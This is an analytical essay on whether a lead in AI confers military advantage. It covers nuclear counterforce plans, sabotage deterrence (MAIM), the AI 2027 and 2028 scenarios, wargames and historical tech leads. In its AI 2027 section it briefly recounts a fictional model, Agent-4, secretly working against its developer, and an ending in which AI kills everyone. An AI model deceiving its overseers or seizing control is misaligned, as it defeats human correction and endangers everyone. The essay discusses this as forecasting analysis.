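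*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a more detailed plan that doesn't need superintelligence or even better robots. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers would detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites would also track the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. Very accurate warheads would destroy the silos, and tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit would stop any missiles that were still launched. Accurate warheads can be small, so Pimpale thinks such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, making the plan affordable by the mid-2030s.

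The plan depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence is uneconomical. It would be economical if interceptors cost only $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold drop in their price. The tenfold drop he forecasts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

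Even a tenfold drop in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence. He examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to save at least two-thirds of everything else, including materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale argues that the price of components also includes research costs. For example, a device that satellites use for navigation can cost over $100,000, although its parts cost a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to the price. Both points are reasonable, but it isn't clear that they would bring the total reduction to tenfold.

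The defender also has cheap options that don't require advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, dummy launchers, and loudspeakers that play recordings of submarines. The attacker's task is much harder because it has to find every launcher and submarine. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. A safer claim is that no computer can locate a submarine from data that no sensor has collected, so the attacker is physically limited by the number of sensors in the sea and in orbit.

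The attack would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every target. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, it is still only 90 percent. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since one good decoy design could fool every sensor of the same type. The attacker also couldn't test the whole operation beforehand.

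Experts disagree about whether the attacker needs to destroy the whole arsenal. Most academics think a handful of surviving warheads is enough to deter an attack, because losing even a few cities would be a catastrophe for any government. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. AI that could destroy 90 percent of an arsenal would matter much more under the US view. Whether such AI brings a decisive advantage by Pimpale's definition depends on how much damage a president considers acceptable, which technical analysis cannot determine.

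Missile defence would have to intercept the surviving missiles in less than 30 minutes, the flight time of most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China. Winter-Levy cites an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival could also get around even a perfect missile defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

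### Outgrowing every rival

AI might also make one country so rich that it could outspend all others. Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots can do physical work. If the leader's economy grew by 30 percent a year and a rival's by 3 percent, the leader's economy would grow tenfold relative to the rival's in ten years, but only 6 percent in three months. Growth therefore gives little military advantage unless the rival goes without the technology for years. The pace of growth also depends on power stations, mines and factories, which take years to build even with good advice from AI.

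Wealth has limited use against a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they can't make it give up its nuclear weapons.

### Who fields the model first

A lead in models reaches the battlefield only after each side's fielding time has passed. If the leader is ahead by *L* months, the period in which only the leader has the capability in the field is

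sole use = *L* + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

If the leader is 3 months ahead but takes 24 months to field a capability that the follower fields in 18, its period of sole use is 3 + 18 − 24 = −3 months, meaning that the follower fields the capability three months before the leader. With the same fielding times, a lead of 8 months gives the leader 2 months of sole use, and a lead of 24 months gives it 18. If the leader kept its 3-month lead but cut its fielding time to 12 months, it would have 9 months of sole use. For a country in this position, faster procurement would help more than doubling or tripling its lead in models.

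Slow military adoption doesn't by itself cancel a lead in AI. If both sides took five years to field a technology, the country with a 3-month lead would still be first by 3 months. The delay would cancel that lead only if the leader took at least 3 months longer than the follower, though a long delay does give the follower more time to steal the technology or find a countermeasure. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless because armed forces need years to absorb AI, which doesn't quite follow. Mitre makes the general point better, telling the senators that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it.

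The faster AI progresses, the greater the disadvantage of fielding new models slowly. In the first example, the follower's forces always use a model three months more advanced than the one the leader's forces have. This gives the follower an advantage of a factor of 1.6 at the present pace of progress, and would give it a factor of 88 at ten times that pace. An intelligence explosion would increase the value of a lead, but the follower could gain the military advantage if the leader's forces were slow to field new models.

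Fielding times also vary by use. An intelligence agency might use a new model to analyze its existing satellite images within weeks, and a hacking unit could be nearly as fast. A fleet of new satellites would take years, and the launches would be publicly visible. Aschenbrenner's claim about months is therefore most plausible for hacking and intelligence analysis, and least plausible for anything that has to be manufactured.

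### Why nuclear weapons blunt a small lead

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed how great powers compete. Before 1945, a war resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, it resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Even if AI helps a country win battles, the losing side can still raise the risk of nuclear war. This limits what the country with the AI lead can demand, especially on matters such as the survival of the enemy's government.

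Aschenbrenner would answer that a superintelligence could destroy the enemy's weapons before the bidding starts. Fearon objects partly to the method, because if one may imagine any ability that physics allows, every defence fails and there is nothing left to discuss. He asks instead what even a very intelligent machine couldn't do. For instance, it couldn't predict a general's coin toss or estimate the odds of success for an untried operation with thousands of steps. These limits seem sound, but they mean only that an attacker couldn't be certain of success, and a reckless leader might attack anyway.

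Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. Threatened states have usually adapted in time, partly because they could see new weapons coming. A sudden improvement in analysing data that a country already collects would be nearly invisible, so a rival might not know that its submarines had become easier to find. He and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, especially if AI goes from human-level to superhuman in a few months. Even then, they expect governments to be slow to trust AI, because a president who acted on an AI's claim to have located every Chinese warhead would risk losing American cities if it were wrong.

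A lead could be useful even if it fell well short of enabling world domination. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI for targeting could seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. His example is China disabling American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A few months of sole use might decide such a war, because it could be over before the other side caught up.

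### Preventive attack and sabotage

Rivals might attack before they know whether a lead is decisive. A preventive attack is one against a rival that is expected to grow stronger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers two motives: denying advanced AI to a rival, and keeping an advantage already gained. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means range from missiles to hacking, bribery and assassination.

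The temptation depends on what the trailing state believes. Suppose it thinks the leader's project has a probability *p* of producing a decisive advantage, and that sabotage would stop the project with probability *q*. If domination would cost the trailing state *D*, and the leader's retaliation would cost it *C*, sabotage pays when

*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose *D* is 100 and *C* is 10. If sabotage works half the time, the state should attack if it estimates *p* at above 20 percent. If better security cuts the success rate to 10 percent, an attack is never worthwhile. But a covert operation might bring much less retaliation. If *C* is 1, sabotage with a 10 percent success rate is worthwhile once *p* is above 10 percent. This is why Mueller warns that poor odds don't deter an attacker who has little to lose by trying.

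The trailing state is less tempted to start a war if AI improves gradually. Pruet and colleagues point out that it does better to wait if each improvement brings only a modest benefit.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a theory of deterrence on this temptation. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the argument, a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every major power expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone, and no one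 has to carry out the threat.

MAIM is partly a prediction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If that is true, threats of sabotage will appear whether or not anyone recommends them, and the practical task is to make them less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think the right stabilising measures could do that.

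Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could stop AI progress permanently. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but not the knowledge of how to train models more efficiently. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need smaller sites and could spread the work over many of them. In the formula, *q* falls over time. AI may also help the project defend its own networks, which would push rivals towards missiles sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nonetheless think deterrence deserves more study, because even a temporary halt would give researchers time to make AI safer.

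MAIM also requires harder judgements than the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on. A government can usually tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it would have much more trouble deciding when a rival's research had become an intolerable threat, especially if the crucial work was a set of experiments inside a data centre. The rival would also struggle to tell whether a failed training run was caused by sabotage or an ordinary software error, and it might retaliate against an attack that never took place.

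China's leaders may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that they might let American companies do the expensive pioneering, steal the results, and count on using the technology better. Sabotage would then destroy something that Beijing hoped to copy. A country that expects to field AI faster than its rival has good reason to choose this strategy, since the sums above show that it could develop models later and still field them first.

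*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that the transition is dangerous but would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In a related RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Spare data centres and well-guarded laboratories would reduce what a rival could gain from a first strike. But Katzke and Futerman's warning about strong security applies here too, because a fearful rival might attack before the defences were ready.

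## Scenarios and simulation games about a national lead

Formulas can't predict whether a fearful rival would attack, or whether a country with a comfortable lead would use it to be careful, so researchers explore these choices with scenarios and games. In a written scenario, the author decides what every government and company does and how the story ends. In a simulation game, different people play the governments and companies and respond to each other's moves, so the outcome can surprise the designers, although they still write the rules.

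### Two versions of 2028

Both scenarios in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* start from a choice in Washington. In the first, the government pays for a crackdown on chip smuggling, stops Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightens controls on chip-making machines and acts against distillation. Chinese labs run short of compute, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is still growing. Chinese labs don't match an American breakthrough from that year until 2029 or 2030. Most foreign customers buy American, and security teams use the models to keep Chinese hackers out of important networks. The lead attracts allies and scientists, who help extend it, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

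In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese labs stay only a few months behind. Beijing deploys its slightly weaker models in the economy and the armed forces faster than the United States does, which shifts the balance of power towards China. Chinese hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

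In the second scenario, the country with the worse models gains the advantage because it fields them faster. Yet the paper also argues that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". If both countries could do that, faster Chinese adoption could save only a few weeks, which would not erase an American lead of a few months. Anthropic could reply that hacking tools spread in weeks while factories and armies take years to change. But then the benefits of even a 24-month lead in models would take years to reach most of the armed forces.

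Both outcomes depend on the assumption that export policy determines compute and compute determines the lead. The paper has no scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or in which Washington does nothing and American companies stay far ahead because they have more money. Beijing is also oddly passive in the first scenario. It subsidises its chip makers and keeps trying to smuggle chips, but it doesn't steal model weights, sabotage a data centre or blockade Taiwan. Theorists of preventive attack would expect a rival facing a large and growing American lead to consider such actions.

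The first scenario would suit Anthropic commercially, since its Chinese competitors lose most of the world market and Washington promotes American AI abroad. It also had political reasons to present itself as an ally of Washington, since it had fallen out with the Pentagon three months earlier. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they made Anthropic unlikely to write a scenario in which export controls fail.

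The Cairo Review objects that Anthropic merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the separate claim that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more convincingly Anthropic describes AI as a potential catastrophe, the more reason Washington has to deny it to China, which deepens suspicion between the two governments. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the American lead is large. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has instead suggested using the lead to build an international oversight system that might include China.

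### AI 2027

Beijing reacts much more strongly in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a detailed story about a race to superintelligence. In mid-2026 the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Beijing therefore begins to merge the country's best researchers into a collective under DeepCent and sends most new chips to one guarded site beside a nuclear power station. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. When officials see the model in February, some suggest nationalising OpenBrain. The president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract.

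The requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents, who use an insider's login to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of Agent-2's weights from each, all in under two hours. American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail because its main site has no outside connections. Military and intelligence staff then join OpenBrain's security team, and the company's employees need security clearances. The company fires or sidelines some foreigners and people worried about AI safety.

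By August DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's models now make its research on algorithms 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, up from ten times in June, so a two-month lead is equivalent to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. It also asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. China raises the idea of an arms control treaty, but no agreement follows.

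Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They want to stop using it, but a pause could let China take the lead. A joint committee of officials and executives has to decide, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee continues the race, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the United States merges its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and builds a safer system, and the committee ends up with enormous power.

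The story depends mainly on AI taking over AI research during 2027. Without that, the White House would not be discussing air strikes over a two-month lead. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story, and their median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035 when they published it. The choice between the endings depends on whether a committee will act on incomplete evidence of danger when a rival is close behind.

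### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions so that readers could check them later. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of December 2027. At 75 percent, the same arithmetic gives late 2028, although they expect slower compute growth to add some delay.

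The claims that matter most for a national lead have a mixed record:

| Claim and its date in the story | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Late 2025: other American labs are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The gap was more like 0 to 2 months |
| Mid-2026: China's best lab is about six months behind | Kimi K3 was about four months behind in July |
| Mid-2026: China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | About 10% of the compute added since 2022 |
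| Mid-2026: Beijing starts to merge its labs | No public sign of a merger |
| Late 2026: the Pentagon expands its contracts with the leading lab | Contracts grew from 2025, but the Pentagon broke with Anthropic |
| February 2027: China steals the best model's weights | Not yet due |

The first row, from the scenario's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, matters because the story depends on the government courting one dominant company. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds some unnerving parallels between the story and real events, but they involve several companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. When it later refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had rejected. A government that can turn to another lab of nearly equal quality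 has much less need to nationalise one.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, also points out that China had played a far smaller part by April 2026 than in the story. Its forecaster moved his date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers only from 2032 to 2031. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the original authors' median dates for automated coding, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent.

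The scenario's decent record so far is only weak evidence for the theft, the threats of war and the AI's betrayal. Those events come later and are based on judgement, whereas the predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely extended existing trends in compute and test scores.

Some of the same people have since written a scenario they recommend, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor's post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a joint regulatory regime as the scenario's central element. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights". This outcome depends much more on the two governments being able to check on each other than on staying ahead.

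Other scenarios do not assume rapid progress. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from a European think tank, includes "The Plateau", in which a shortage of training data slows progress, American investment stalls and small, cheap models become dominant. The leading country would then gain little from its lead.

### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running series of games on this subject is *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had eight to twelve players in four teams representing the American government, the Chinese government, and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

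Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can range from funding a university to blockading an island, and divides its researchers among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. It can keep either kind of decision secret. All the teams commit before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides the results, often with dice. The game tracks each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and hacking power. "Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. Any team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

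The teams usually split along national lines. Players running the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at one table and planned together without being told to. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they often wanted favours in return and deceived it far more than the Chinese company deceived its own. Joint organisations typically appeared in the middle of a game. Towards the end, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often formed a public-private partnership or bought a majority stake.

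In the American partnerships, the companies usually kept the final decision on deploying the AI, and the government protected them. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation solved the coordination problem best, especially alongside an international agreement, but this combination was rare. When states did agree to slow down or build the AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would cheat, and at least one usually did.

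Leads in the games seldom lasted, and theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. One side was often ahead in AI research while the other was ahead in hacking, so a successful theft in the last turn could erase years of advantage. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. In "quite a few" games the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it, usually by hacking or conventional force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the later games, China seized factories in Taiwan because it needed chips, which slowed American research but did not stop it.

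No team that reached the most advanced AI ever delayed deploying it over safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk, and their companies had warned governments throughout the game about how serious it was. This counts against the hope that a leader will use its extra months for precautions, at least when it decides only after reaching the most advanced AI. Games tended to go better when players paused earlier, before anyone had such an AI.

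### Players, judges and dice

Most players were young, educated and comfortably off Europeans or North Americans. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They probably knew more about AI than most ministers but less about commanding an army or winning an election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one, which gives little reason to trust a British student's portrayal of Chinese leaders. The finding that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing America mostly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

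The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper, a limitation they acknowledge. Some of their findings come partly from the game's design. An American team that wanted to nationalise a company had to pass extra tests, representing opposition in Congress or a lawsuit, so American nationalisation was bound to be rarer. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to unsettle the players. That left the governments little time to respond, and slow government was a recurring result.

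The rule for the ending also favours a merger. Each deploying team rolls separately, and a single unsafe AI spoils the outcome for everyone. Suppose each AI has a 70 percent chance of being safe. The game then ends well 70 percent of the time with one project, 49 percent (0.7²) with two, and 34 percent with three. Merging two projects would raise the chance of a good ending from 49 to 70 percent even if the merged team were no more careful. The game therefore can't test whether mergers make AI safer, because part of the answer is built into its rules.

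For the same reasons, an outcome that occurs in a third of the games doesn't have a one-in-three chance of happening in reality. The games all began from similar conditions, and the same few people wrote the rules and shared lessons as they went along, so the 43 games are closer to variations on one opinion than to 43 independent observations. The paper also reports frequencies vaguely, mostly as "often" or "in a few games", and the facilitators filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43.

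Still, a player who launches an attack can explain why it seemed sensible, and a government can look for ways to make such an attack less tempting. After years of running the game, the facilitators became more worried about a war over AI. They now think a promise between the rivals to respect each other's independence, made before anyone wins, is critical, because otherwise the losing side sees the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. They even became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement.

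*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises as well as its authors' forecasts, so it isn't fully independent of the evidence from such exercises. If the exercises and the scenario both include a last-minute attack by the losing side, that may be because the same small community of researchers finds the idea plausible.

AI models can also play the games themselves, which makes repetition much easier. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every rival six times and a copy of itself once. The models led two nuclear superpowers and chose their moves simultaneously, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other had the stronger army and a leader who took more risks. Because these differences always came together,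 the games can't isolate how much the technology was worth. They are also limited as evidence about human leaders, because a language model loses nothing real in a nuclear war.

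## History: earlier consortia and earlier technological leads

Governments have brought rival companies into joint research before, and great powers have held technological leads for years. Their leaders had real cities and armies to lose, unlike players in a game, and the outcomes are known.

### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 Japanese politicians heard that the American company IBM was planning computers built on very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips with far more components than existing ones. The ruling party thought Japan's computer makers were too divided to compete, so it pushed Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a four-year research programme. All five complained. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara 1983) reports that they wanted subsidies without interference and accepted the plan to get the money.

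Japan's VLSI project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) between 1976 and 1980. The state provided roughly 43 percent of this as interest-free loans that the companies had to repay. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* calls the public money a subsidy, but by Sakakibara's account the only subsidy was the interest the companies didn't have to pay.

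About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked together in a wing of an NEC laboratory. They studied problems that every chip maker had, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and growing purer crystals. The companies kept applied work in two separate groups of laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba. The joint laboratory also left out design techniques close to actual products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

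Even this limited sharing was difficult. The companies argued for half a year over where to put the laboratory and for about a year over what to study. The managing director, a retired official named Masato Nebashi, spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to get them to talk to each other. The project applied for more than 1,000 patents, but only 16 percent of the applications had joint inventors from different companies.

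The manager of the VLSI project's laboratory said the project had brought Japan level with IBM in chip technology. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in the world market for memory chips. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, note that observers also credit parallel projects at NTT, the state telephone company. Fransman (2009), in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, writes that Japan had already narrowed the gap considerably by 1976. The project probably helped, but nobody can say how far Japan would have caught up without it.

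### Sematech

The Japanese success alarmed American chip makers and the Pentagon, which didn't want its weapons to depend on foreign chips. In 1987 the government and 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up Sematech, a consortium to improve manufacturing. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts its budget at about $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department paid just under half. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent engineers to a shared site in Texas. A member could leave on two years' notice, compared with 30 days in the sample Genesis agreements.

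Sematech's members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they competed on those processes and were reluctant to share them. In its second year, Sematech therefore shifted to working mainly with suppliers of chip-making equipment. Its spending on projects with these suppliers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech now gave cash to equipment companies instead of developing better ways to make chips.

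Sematech began as a national consortium but later admitted foreign companies. By the mid-1990s the industry needed equipment for larger silicon wafers, and developing it would probably cost more than $10 billion. Sematech therefore set up a subsidiary whose 13 members included Samsung, Siemens and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. By 1999 the whole consortium had become international. Frontier AI also keeps getting more expensive, so a national AI consortium could eventually face the same pressure to admit foreign partners.

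### What the consortia achieved

The American share of the chip market recovered after 1987, but exchange rates and much else changed in the same years. Irwin and Klenow therefore asked more narrowly whether membership in Sematech changed how much a company spent on research.

Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1 percent of their sales, and the government doubles the total. Each member has access to research worth 28 percent of its own sales. If a fraction *θ* of that research replaces work the company would have done itself, its total research spending, including the fee, falls by (28*θ* − 1) percent of sales, so membership saves money once *θ* is above 1/28, or about 3.6 percent. Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chip companies and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that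 the members were mainly avoiding duplicate work, which the members had good reason to do without a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found substantial errors in those results. With more companies and years, they still found that members probably spent somewhat less on research, but the estimates varied a lot between versions of the calculation. They put more trust in the members' decision to keep the consortium going, and to pay more than before, after the subsidy ended in 1996. That decision is good evidence that Sematech was useful to its members. It doesn't show that American technology advanced faster, because a company can save money on research without making any more discoveries.

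Sematech's work also had a short time horizon, usually three to five years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* describes much of American consortia's work as closer to adopting technology than creating it. For Sematech, this included writing performance standards for new machines. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* credits Sematech with spurring the industry's shared road maps, which showed suppliers what chip makers would need and when.

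The broadest evidence comes from Japan. *Japanese Research Consortia*, by Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), found that companies that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Their later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, used patents to compare roughly 145 consortia from 1980 to 1992. The consortia did best when they focused on basic research and when members could learn a lot from each other. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though the evidence for this was weaker. A merger of frontier AI labs would combine direct competitors whose training runs lead straight to products. Joint work on security or safety testing fits the successful pattern better.

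Technical conditions also helped the VLSI project. In the late 1970s, the fineness of the lines a company could draw on a chip depended almost entirely on one kind of machine, so the partners could improve that machine without first solving other technical problems. In later chips, materials, machines and designs all affected one another. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura 2009) describes two later consortia that worked on such connected problems in the same building. They barely collaborated, learned of each other's results at public seminars, and did nearly the same research. Frontier AI is probably more like the later chips, because the data, training method and hardware all affect each other.

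### A project that the state owned

The Manhattan Project was organised very differently. The US government paid for all of it, about $2 billion at the time, and owned the factories, the patents and the bombs. At its peak the project employed around 130,000 people. Companies built and ran the plants as contractors. DuPont, which built the plutonium works, asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

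| | VLSI project | Sematech | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five competing companies | 14 competing companies at the start | Government, universities and contractors |
| Public share of the money | About 43%, as loans | Just under half, until 1996 | All |
| Work done jointly | Basic manufacturing research | Mostly better equipment from suppliers | The whole weapon |
| What members kept back | Product design and applied work | Their own manufacturing processes | Very little, since they had no competing product |

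The Manhattan Project's contractors could cooperate because none of them sold atomic bombs commercially. Today's AI labs sell the technology that a national project would need, so the chip consortia are a better guide to how the labs would behave. The Manhattan Project is more useful as a precedent for state ownership. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a government commission and ended the sharing of weapons secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. That precedent would give an ally reason to be cautious about joining an AI project with the United States.

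### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The American lead was therefore 49 months, about ten times the present lead in AI models. For most of that time the country had very few bombs. Declassified American figures and outside estimates of the Soviet arsenal give these totals:

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
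|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. The historian David Alan Rosenberg has shown that the early bombs were unassembled and that a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. President Truman received his first formal briefing on the size of the stockpile in April 1947, and it shocked him. The United States had invented the weapon in 1945 but didn't have a large arsenal until about 1949, when most of its lead was gone.

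American officials tried to gain from the monopoly anyway. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. The press described them as atomic bombers, but none could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May, mainly because the Western airlift had kept the city supplied.

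While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, communists took full control of Czechoslovakia and were winning the civil war in China. The monopoly may still have prevented something worse. Stalin didn't shoot down the planes supplying West Berlin or invade Western Europe, and fear of the bomb could be one reason, though it is hard to prove why someone didn't start a war.

### Why the monopoly gave so little leverage

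The shortage of bombs was part of the reason. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. It also concluded that the attack wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe. So even without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe, which Washington valued.

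The threat to use the bomb was also hard to believe in an ordinary dispute. Few people thought Truman would destroy Moscow over who governed Poland or over road access to Berlin, and he disliked the weapon too much to hint often at using it. Stalin exploited this by acting unimpressed. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, while he secretly gave his own bomb project almost unlimited resources. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs had also passed on production figures that let Soviet analysts estimate how small the American stockpile was.

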